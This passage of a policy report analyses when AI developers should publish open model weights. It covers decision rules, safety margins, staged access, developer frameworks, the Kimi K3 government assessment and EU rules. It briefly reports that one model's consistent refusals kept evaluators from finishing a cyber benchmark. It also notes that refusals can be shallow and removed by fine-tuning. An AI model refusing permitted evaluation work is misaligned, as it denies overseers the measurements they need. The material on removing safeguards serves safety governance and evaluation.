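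If the delay is long enough, the loss it causes outweighs the option value of waiting. In the example, waiting for the perfect test is no longer worthwhile once that loss exceeds 76 units, and for the imperfect test the limit is 43.6. Waiting may also not be worthwhile if the test is weak. If the loss from delay is still 10 units and the test still stops 10% of safe models, the test has to catch at least 26% of dangerous ones for waiting to be better than publishing immediately.

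The calculation also changes if an equal model is already public. Suppose people could already do 90% of the harm with that model, so publishing a dangerous one adds only 200 units of harm. Publishing immediately is now worth 100 − 8 = 92, which is better than the 86 from a perfect test. But an equal public model probably reduces the benefit of release too. If the benefit, the harm and the loss from delay all fell by 90%, waiting for the test would still be better. A developer that points to an existing model to justify publishing immediately has to show that the extra harm has shrunk more than the extra benefit.

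*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds that waiting can delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy a hosted one through its answers or find a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital can't. Withholding the weights gives an advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster, and publishing them helps the slower group more. In one of Commey's examples, publishing adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers over a year as to the defenders.

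Criminals with few resources may have no comparable model until someone publishes one. So a developer can't justify release just by showing that a foreign government already has an equally capable model. It also has to count the people who would gain the ability for the first time.

A developer can try to make the delay useful by giving defenders early access while it withholds the weights. Commey calculates the chance that a defender finishes deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

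P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. The length of a delay is a poor measure of how much protection it gives. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year delay gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and a longer delay would hardly improve it. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same delay gives defenders a 70% chance.

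Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about early access in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which models software security as a race. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for people to install it, whereas attackers only need a working exploit. If both sides get a better model at the same time, attackers still have fewer steps to complete, but giving it to defenders first improves their results. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

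The two models' conclusions differ mainly because Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay a generation behind until public release, while Commey assumes they can find substitutes. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models. Their argument is sound when a developer has a real lead, but a company shouldn't rely on it if rivals have nearly matched its model.

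### Setting a safety margin

Once further testing no longer pays, the developer has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. It can make two mistakes, publishing a dangerous model or refusing to publish a safe one, and their costs determine the highest acceptable chance that the model is over the capability threshold:

acceptable chance = cost of wrong refusal / (cost of wrong refusal + cost of wrong release)

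In the example, a wrong refusal loses 100 units and a wrong release loses 1,900, so the highest acceptable chance of danger is 100 / 2,000, or 5%. The limit should be much lower while a useful test is still available. Publishing without first running the perfect test makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 0.5%, or below about 1.5% for the imperfect test.

A safety margin turns this acceptable chance into a maximum test score. The developer has to allow for the error in its forecast, for abilities that its own testers failed to draw out, and for later improvements by other people. It can write the margin as:

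margin = e + g + z × √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

Here e is how much more ability the developer expects attackers to draw out of the model than its testers did, and g is the gain it expects from later methods. The numbers s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the standard errors of the forecast, of e and of g. The multiplier z depends on the acceptable chance. If the errors are normally distributed, z is about 1.64 for a 5% chance.

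Suppose the developer thinks a model becomes dangerous if attackers can eventually get it to score 50% on a cyber test. As in the earlier worked example, the developer converts scores to log-odds, so 50% becomes zero. It gives its forecast a standard error of 0.3. It expects better elicitation to add 0.3 (standard error 0.2) and later methods to add 0.6 (standard error 0.4). These numbers are invented.

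The combined error is 0.54, so the margin is 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.64 × 0.54, or about 1.79. A log-odds of −1.79 converts to a score of 14%. The developer should publish only if its forecast is 14% or lower, even though the score it fears is 50%. The cutoff depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong refusal:

| Cost of a wrong release compared with a wrong refusal | Acceptable chance of crossing the threshold | Highest forecast score at which to publish |
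|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | 21% |
| 19 times | 5% | 14% |
| 99 times | 1% | 10% |

The errors may not be independent, because a team that underestimates what attackers can do today may underestimate future methods for the same reason. If all three errors always moved together, the 5% cutoff would fall from 14% to 8%. Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic, since some forecasts in earlier sections missed by far more than their typical error. However, a developer that has already done worst-case fine-tuning should make a smaller allowance for elicitation, or it will count the same gap twice.

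The developer of a hosted model could leave later gains out of the margin if it reliably retested the model and restricted access as methods improved. With the same numbers, its cutoff would be 29%, twice the cutoff for open weights. This calculation puts numbers on a recommendation by Tse and colleagues that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. They also want developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models, because nobody can be sure how long the safeguards will last.

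Developers have published little about how they set such margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company as saying it may test its models more often, or change the result that triggers an alert, if its "safety buffer" becomes too small. The review gave the company 25% for explaining how it accounts for later post-training gains, and asked which improvements and forecasts the buffer was meant to cover.

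### Competing decision rules

People disagree about whether a developer should weigh expected benefits against expected harms. Suppose the hypothetical model has passed the imperfect test and has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it is worth about 73 units on average, so an expected-value rule favors release. A strict precautionary rule would forbid release, and so would a 1% limit on the chance of catastrophe.

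Expected value has the advantage of counting both mistakes. It gives a developer a reason to keep testing when another test is worthwhile and to stop when it isn't. However, small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. If the chance of danger before testing were 6% instead of 4%, immediate release would have an expected loss of 20 units instead of an expected gain of 20. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, as the experts' disagreement about outbreak risk showed.

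In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to base common safety thresholds on expected harm. They multiply the estimated harm by a number that depends on how people access the model, which is one for a public API, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open weights. They chose these multipliers themselves, as illustrations. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

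Commey's results are similarly sensitive to the choice of assumptions. He compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the model permanently under the developer's control was best in 18% of them. With a narrower range of assumptions the share was 8%, and with a wider range it was 32%. Commey points out that these shares aren't probabilities.

A precautionary rule relies less on these numbers. The best argument for it is that society can recover from a lost benefit but may not recover from a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts cost-benefit analysis for most releases but calls it irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which experts were divided over whether the law should ban such models.

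Precaution gives no clear answer when withholding a model is also dangerous. A developer that withholds a model useful for defense might leave hospitals exposed to attacks the model could have helped prevent. The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where waiting may avoid wasted spending but lets irreversible warming continue. Mougan and colleagues offer regulators a more workable version of precaution, in which evaluators keep testing until they are confident enough in their risk estimate, but the burden of each test must be reasonable for the information it provides. Someone must still decide how much confidence is enough.

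In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against spending political effort on a preemptive ban. He expects AI to make attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic, and thinks governments will act quickly after the first small disaster. He says the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible.

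His argument is more convincing for cyber attacks, which are frequent and often visible, than for biology. Irreversibility weakens it in both cases, because a government that reacts to a disaster can stop the next release, but people will still have the weights that caused it. Waiting for a warning is therefore safer if the models published before it comes are well short of the most dangerous level.

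Other industries often set fixed limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. American aviation guidance limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A limit agreed in advance makes it harder for a company to let a promised launch date influence its decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

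Such a limit is only as useful as the risk estimates compared with it. Aircraft makers can test parts and study decades of flights, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic misuse. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit may also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and treating the risk estimate as one consideration among several. A limit on each release also doesn't cap the total risk from many releases.

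The remaining approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer knows most about the model, can test it most cheaply and chose to create the risk, so unanswered questions should count against release. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) uses a limited form of this reasoning. In many cases, it calls for companies to adopt safety measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

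But no finite set of tests can prove that a model is harmless. As the earlier calculation showed, testers need about 30,000 straight failures to rule out a success rate of one in 10,000, and even that result covers only the methods they tried. If the standard of proof is too high, the rule amounts to a ban. A demanding but achievable standard may still favor the largest companies, because they can afford to gather the most evidence. Regulators could partly avoid this by telling developers in advance which tests would be enough and paying for some of them.

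### The costs of wrongly withholding a model

All of these rules work badly if the developer ignores the benefits lost by withholding the model. The developer can limit the loss from a wrong refusal by reversing it later, but can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime. Suppose the 100 units of benefit would arrive evenly over two years, and new evidence clears the model after six months. The wrong refusal then loses 25 units instead of 100, and the acceptable chance of danger falls from 5% to 1.3%. If no such evidence ever arrives, the wrong refusal loses all 100 units.

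Part of what is lost by withholding the weights is research that requires access to them. A developer can allow some of this research by giving the weights to vetted researchers, but it then controls who studies the model and might exclude its critics.

Withholding weights can also weaken defenders. After closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its servers, its staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines to finish analyzing more than 17,000 recorded events. Running the model locally also kept the sensitive files away from outside companies, according to Commey. This is good evidence that some defenders need a model they can run themselves, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the same access. Hospitals and incident responders could hold a vetted private copy, or the provider of a hosted model could give them an emergency exemption from its filters.

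Concentrated power is harder to fix with special access. If only a few companies have the most capable models, they can decide which uses to allow, raise prices or cut off a customer. Alexander thinks open weights could determine whether ordinary people own the AI they depend on or use it on a company's terms. Giving a hospital a private copy wouldn't solve this, because the company would still choose who gets one. But publishing one model doesn't guarantee independence, because most people can't afford the hardware to run the largest models.

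This loss is difficult to express in the same units as deaths or stolen money, but leaving it out means valuing it at zero. In the example, if less concentrated power were worth another 100 units, the benefit of release would double to 200 and the break-even chance of danger would rise from 5% to 10%. A developer that relies on this argument should say how much extra risk it thinks the benefit justifies.

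### Who should set the tolerance

Most of the people a misused model would harm have no say in its release and receive none of the profits. In the invented example, suppose the developer gains the full 100 units but would pay for only 5% of the damage. A dangerous release would then cost it 100 units instead of 2,000. Publishing immediately would be worth 100 − 4 = 96 to the developer, while waiting for a perfect test would be worth only 86, so it would skip a test that is very valuable to everyone else.

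Commey notes the opposite bias, in which a company with a profitable hosted model may withhold weights to protect its revenue even if publishing them would help society more. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes this commercial choice in terms of option value, since a company that keeps its model closed can still open it later. But it compares the company's profits under each choice, and comparing public benefits and harms may lead to a different decision.

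A developer therefore shouldn't set the risk tolerance alone, whatever its interests. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate body to set it, and suggest that public consultation could inform the decision. Setting it means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much people should spend to reduce a risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Technical staff can explain the consequences of each choice, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to choose for everyone else.

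Common limits would also reduce the pressure on companies to copy the least careful competitor. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum that outsiders can check, with each company free to be stricter. Such a minimum is most useful if the regulator can see the evidence behind the estimate, including the safety margin and the results of failed tests.

Even a legitimate national regulator represents only some of the people at risk. Anyone in the world can download published weights, and an attacker in one country can use them against people in another. A government that accepts a higher risk to help its own companies accepts part of that risk on behalf of people in other countries, who can't vote that government out.

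## How developers set release policies and stage access

Most developers still decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to publish. Some widen access in stages, for example from vetted testers to a hosted service to public weights, and use what they learn at each stage to decide on the next.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI carried out the earliest well-known staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it had trained in four sizes. When it announced the model on February 14, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version on August 20, and the full 1.5-billion version on November 5.

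In the meantime, OpenAI let outside researchers study the larger versions. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news articles. The average score out of ten was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. Each version had about twice as many parameters as the one before, but the second doubling raised the score much less than the first. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model, which is an early form of the argument from marginal risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, and the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

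Testers could measure the full model directly because it already existed, so OpenAI didn't have to forecast its abilities from the smaller versions. But OpenAI still had to extrapolate how people would use it. By November, it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the published versions. This was somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI had not yet released the version it feared most, and people using the smaller ones for propaganda had no reason to report it.

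Many researchers objected to OpenAI's whole approach. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, accused the company of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought the publicity exaggerated the danger of an incremental advance.

Withholding the full model also delayed public access to a similar one by only about six months. On August 22, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's last stage therefore added little to what people could already download. It is impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February.

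### What each level of access reveals

GPT-2's stages differed in model size. A developer can also keep the model fixed and change how people access it, and each kind of access produces different evidence. In its July 2026 proposal, Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with hosted access for a small group, widens to a monitored public service and may eventually reach open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as a possible step in between.

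Vetted testers can try difficult and dangerous tasks that a developer wouldn't want the public to attempt, and can start fixing the problems they find. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organizations through Project Glasswing so they could prepare their defenses before the public had access. But this testing covers only the methods that the invited testers think of. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, prompts can establish only a minimum for how badly a model might behave. Refusals may prevent testers from establishing even that. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI, a nonprofit, couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of them. A developer that wants outsiders to measure a model's abilities has to give them a version that doesn't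 refuse.

The result also depends on which attackers the testers are supposed to represent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticizes developers for often leaving this vague and proposes that they describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Two weeks of testing by well-funded experts may reveal little about what a novice could do in a year, and vice versa. A developer that writes down the profile in advance can't choose the most convenient attacker after seeing the results.

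Hosted use by the public produces evidence on a much larger scale. The developer can see which harmful requests people make, how they get around refusals and whether anyone finds a use that the testers missed. Casper and colleagues consider this chance to notice unexpected uses a benefit of staged deployment. However, a quiet trial period is weak evidence about what will happen after the weights are public. Suppose N people use the service, monitoring would catch a share d of those who tried to misuse it in some severe way, and it catches nobody. The 95% upper limit on the share who tried is roughly:

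3 / (N × d)

With 200,000 users and monitoring that would catch half the attempts, the upper limit on the share of users who would attempt an attack is 0.003%. If five million people later downloaded the model and behaved like the hosted users, up to 150 of them might try. But someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, and may wait for the weights to be published. If monitoring had deterred nine of every ten such people, up to 1,500 of those who downloaded the model might try.

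With hosted fine-tuning, users can train the model on their own examples while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can study which kinds of training make the model more dangerous, which it can't learn from ordinary use. Customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, can also write their own training procedures. The company says such access allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted use does, but less serious misuse than open weights do, because the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound.

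*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise argues that a provider can detect and stop an attack made through hosted fine-tuning. The provider may still miss an attack, however. Hosted fine-tuning also can't reproduce some things people do with downloaded weights, such as editing them directly or merging the model with another.

Approved download gives selected people the weights themselves, which is the best way to find out how fragile a model's safeguards are. Thinking Machines notes that researchers needed open weights to discover that refusals can be shallow, sometimes depending on the first few tokens of an answer. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals and universities restrict access to medical databases.

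Releasing weights only to selected researchers won't show how many people would misuse the model, because those researchers don't behave like the general public. They can also leak the weights. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A restricted release may therefore become an unrestricted one without the developer's consent, and the developer should prepare for that before approving any recipients.

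Once a model's weights are public, its developer can gather evidence about unrestricted use, but too late to change the decision to publish them. That evidence is also incomplete, because the developer can learn from the modified versions people share and the misuse that comes to light, but can't see what people do privately. Public repositories host millions of models, many of them altered copies of a few original releases, and nobody routinely tests these copies before people use them. Casper and colleagues point out that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that violate their rules, and that testing thousands of models by tampering with them would take a lot of computing power.

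### When to take the next step

Thinking Machines' rule is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. A model does not have to reach the last step. A model that seems too dangerous today might become safe to publish later if defenders fix enough of the weaknesses it could exploit.

The company admits that it hasn't settled the most important details of this approach. It doesn't yet know what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes in a model should halt the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish more specific criteria as it learns from Inkling and later models. Until then, two people who accept the same rule could still disagree completely about what to do after a month of hosted use without incident.

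Before opening a hosted service, a developer could write down which results would stop it from releasing the weights, who will judge them and how long the trial will last. It could also set a target for defenders, such as how many critical flaws they should have fixed by the end of the trial. Another criterion could be a limit on the misuse rate. The developer can use the calculation above to work out how many users it needs to observe, and how good its monitoring has to be, to rule out a rate above that limit. It still has to guess how many attackers the monitoring deters.

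The date of the next stage should depend on what developers learn from the current one. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights publicly when it opened the hosted service, so a bad result would have forced it to break the promise or ignore the result. A fixed date can still give defenders a head start, but the earlier stages then only delay the release instead of informing the decision.

Thinking Machines warns that the stages have to move quickly, because AI advances fast enough for defensive lessons to go out of date. Defenders also learn most by working with capable models, but any group given access may include someone who will misuse them. Staged release can reduce this tension by admitting defenders first. However, the earlier stages on a hosted service can't directly test what happens once the weights are published, when the developer can no longer monitor users or cut off their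 access.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed recent attempt to turn these ideas into a procedure is the open-weight framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model.
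- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without safeguards, especially abilities that would remove the main obstacle to causing harm.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cyber defenses or checks on DNA orders.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The framework sets a lower capability threshold for open-weight models because publishing the weights makes the environment less predictable and brings in more potential attackers.

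The framework divides attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to organizations with resources comparable to the developer's. Tse and colleagues emphasize that these groups affect one another, since ordinary users can run a model that a professional team has modified and uploaded.

After weighing the four dimensions, the developer puts the model in one of three zones.

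| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after hostile modification | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricts or stages access, for example through a hosted service or approved researchers |
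| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones release until a new assessment |

A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk remains acceptable after someone uncensors it or maliciously fine-tunes it, so a developer can't put it there just because it refuses harmful requests. The developer needs evidence from a test like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage.

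A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simpler evaluation. Developers should repeat the affected tests after a material change in the training data, the post-training methods, the model's design, its ability to use tools or act as an agent, or the way they release it. This rule would have covered GLM-5.3, whose gains came from post-training alone. It also applies when a developer moves a model from a hosted service to public weights.

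The framework gives no numerical thresholds. It takes its definitions of unacceptable harm and early warning signs from a companion framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and calls for a holistic judgment. It doesn't specify how much lower the threshold for open weights should be, what test score would move a model from green to yellow, or how to measure resilience. The framework states that developers with different risk tolerances will reach different conclusions about the same model, so a company could follow it carefully and still publish a model that another company would consider unacceptable.

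Resilience is especially hard to apply. According to the framework, the same model could be safe for one society and too dangerous for another, depending on their defenses. But a developer can't limit published weights to countries with good defenses. A developer that takes resilience seriously therefore has to consider the societies least able to cope, and the framework has no rule for doing so.

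Z.ai's involvement makes the framework more likely to influence real releases, but the company is also judging its own conduct. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its source is Z.ai's own August 14 announcement, which came two weeks before the weights were released and so can't confirm that the company did what it planned.

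### The written policies of four developers

Many large developers also have their own policies. Zhang traces their spread to the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where companies agreed to explain how they would manage severe risks. The policies consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model passes a capability threshold, the company has to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. Nearly all the policies include thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang adds that nobody knows how well companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

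OpenAI's policy is the clearest on how to test a model before publishing its weights. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for testers to match their effort to the access users will have. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, that effort includes fine-tuning the model. OpenAI applied this rule to gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it. This nearly rules out publishing such a model's weights, since few safeguards still work after publication. But the policy doesn't set a numerical margin below High for open weights.

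Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more explicit about margins. The 2025 versions set an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. The gap between the threshold and the critical level has to cover any improvement between tests. That may be enough for a hosted model, but published weights would need a larger margin, like the one calculated in the previous section, to cover improvements other people make after release.

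The same framework calls for stronger protection against theft of a model's weights as its abilities approach a dangerous level. Publishing the weights would make that protection useless. Google has used lighter checks for its weaker open-weight Gemma models. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said it had tested whether the model could help people make harmful substances because its scientific skills had improved, and that the results indicated a low risk.

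Meta has a longer history of publishing strong models, but a poor record of showing how it applied its policy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the company released Llama 4's weights without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to doing so. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's newer policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2, as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. If Meta can't rely on monitoring to correct an error, it needs a larger safety margin before release. The acknowledgment is useful, but outsiders can't determine from it alone how large that margin is.

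Mistral, the French developer, had the least extensive policy of the four in mid-2025. Özcan and colleagues found that it had published a system for moderating what users type into its models, but no framework for testing dangerous capabilities. Such moderation provides almost no protection when a model's weights are open. Mistral had also reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice, whose requirements are much more extensive.

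*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) appears to count Mistral Large 4, the company's latest large model, among the open-weight models in its October comparison, which would mean that the model's weights are public. Mistral Large 4 tied with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 for a perfect score on one stage of a cybersecurity test that ends with writing rules to detect attacks. That is a defensive task, and a good score on it is no substitute for worst-case fine-tuning before release. But the result shows that Mistral's models are now good enough at some security work for the company's testing policy to matter.

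Developers differ widely in how careful they are. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may publish, with little testing, a model that another would have considered too dangerous. They propose that all developers make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Such a rule would need shared tests and thresholds, or each company would still decide for itself what counts as demonstrated safety.

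### How often developers test for modification

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organization RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and miss risks that arise when people can download the weights. They propose four approaches that account for these risks, labeled PE1 to PE4. They also checked developers' practices against these approaches for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

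Too little testing of modified models seems to be a large part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the RAND review as part of its evidence that developers rarely study what their models could do after malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. This makes gpt-oss a likely candidate for the one family that met all four.

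Several things could explain the low number. Developers use tests carried over from hosted models, where they could assume that safeguards would stay in place. Worst-case fine-tuning is expensive for a large model, takes time just before a launch and may produce a result that the company doesn't want. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so a developer that pays for the work can still be criticized for doing it badly, as OpenAI was, while a competitor that skips it avoids the expense and the criticism.

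This count of model families treats weak models the same as strong ones. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a model well below the frontier would need only light testing, and skipping a costly experiment on it might be reasonable. The review also ended before some of the most capable releases of 2026 and before Thinking Machines ran its fine-tuning study on Inkling, so a later count might look somewhat better. But the 37 families span 16 months in which open-weight models came within months of the closed frontier, and most of their developers published weights without using any of the four approaches that Paskov and colleagues consider proportionate to the risk.

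## What governments require and test

Few governments require the tests that most developers skip. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models, while the United States relies on voluntary testing and China has mostly encouraged openness. In July 2026, British and American officials tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The case shows how much a government can learn about a model in that time, but also that it can do little without power over the release.

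### The Kimi K3 assessment

The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on July 23, a week after K3's hosted launch and four days before the date Moonshot had promised for the weights. The assessment compared K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities, and with the leading American models, which are closed. The table also uses more exact scores from The Decoder.

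| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the simulated network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Arbitrary code execution, the most serious result ExploitBench records, means that an attacker can run any program on the target. K3's score therefore reflects only partial progress. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar vulnerabilities, K3's true rate of achieving arbitrary code execution could still be as high as about 7%.

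K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. This was a serious weakness in the hosted service, but it mattered less for the decision about the weights, since people can remove an open-weight model's refusals. It also made the scores easier to interpret, because refusals did not lower them. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the same reason. But they tested K3 as Moonshot hosted it, so the scores don't measure how capable it could become with fine-tuning.

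The network attack begins with exploring the system and ends with stealing data. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 of 32 probably means completing less than half of the work. The simulation was also built with a route to the goal, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so six or seven times in earlier tests. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for K3's true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

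Officials could reasonably use the result to compare K3 with existing models. Publishing K3 would give people an open-weight model more capable of cyber attacks than any they already had, though much less capable than the best closed models. Officials could warn companies with poorly defended networks or ask Moonshot to wait, but they couldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing. In their assessment, they took no position on whether it should. They also set no score at which publication would be too dangerous, so even a government with the power to block K3 would have had to choose a limit. Moonshot released the weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

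The Decoder offers a possible reason why K3 did much better on general tests than on cyber tests. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 little about attacks. This explanation rests on an allegation, but it gives governments another reason to test dangerous capabilities directly rather than infer them from general scores.

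### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong in this category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

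Developers can calculate before training whether a model will cross the compute limit. But compute can rank a weaker model above a better one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. At that rate, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would cross the limit after about 34 trillion tokens. V4.1-Flash, with at most 16 billion, would need about 104 trillion, although DeepSeek says it is the better model. The Commission's power to add models is therefore important, but the Commission has to recognize the danger in time to use that power.

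Under the EU AI Act, publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt it from the rules on systemic risk. The Act excuses developers of less capable open-source models from some paperwork, since outsiders can already inspect much of what the paperwork would describe, but being able to inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it safe. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks they find. They also have to report serious incidents and protect their systems against intrusion.

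The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

The Code covers much of what makes a release decision difficult. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but they must explain the assumptions behind it. The Code doesn't require them to publish how accurately results from their small models predicted those of large ones.

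Under the Code, testers eliciting a model's capabilities should match the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse it. Safeguards should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. A developer that intends to publish weights would struggle to meet that standard by only prompting the original model. But the Code doesn't prescribe a specific experiment, so companies can still disagree about how much fine-tuning is enough.

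The Code also calls for a safety margin, which must allow for improvements after the assessment, abilities that testers failed to draw out, and safeguards that people might bypass. Companies should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. These are mostly the same allowances as in the margin formula in the section on deciding under uncertainty, but the Code gives no numbers, so two companies could follow it and set very different cutoffs.

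A company can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published, or have passed the full assessment. The company must also know enough about it to compare the two, and have no other reason to consider the reference model's risk unacceptable. This is stricter than the usual marginal-risk argument, because it isn't enough that people can already download an equally dangerous model. But the comparison relies partly on quick benchmarks, and a small test can miss a real difference, as the calculations on marginal risk showed.

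Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open weights. The Code therefore puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning people who build on the model. The possible safeguards it lists include keeping the weights private at first and widening access in stages.

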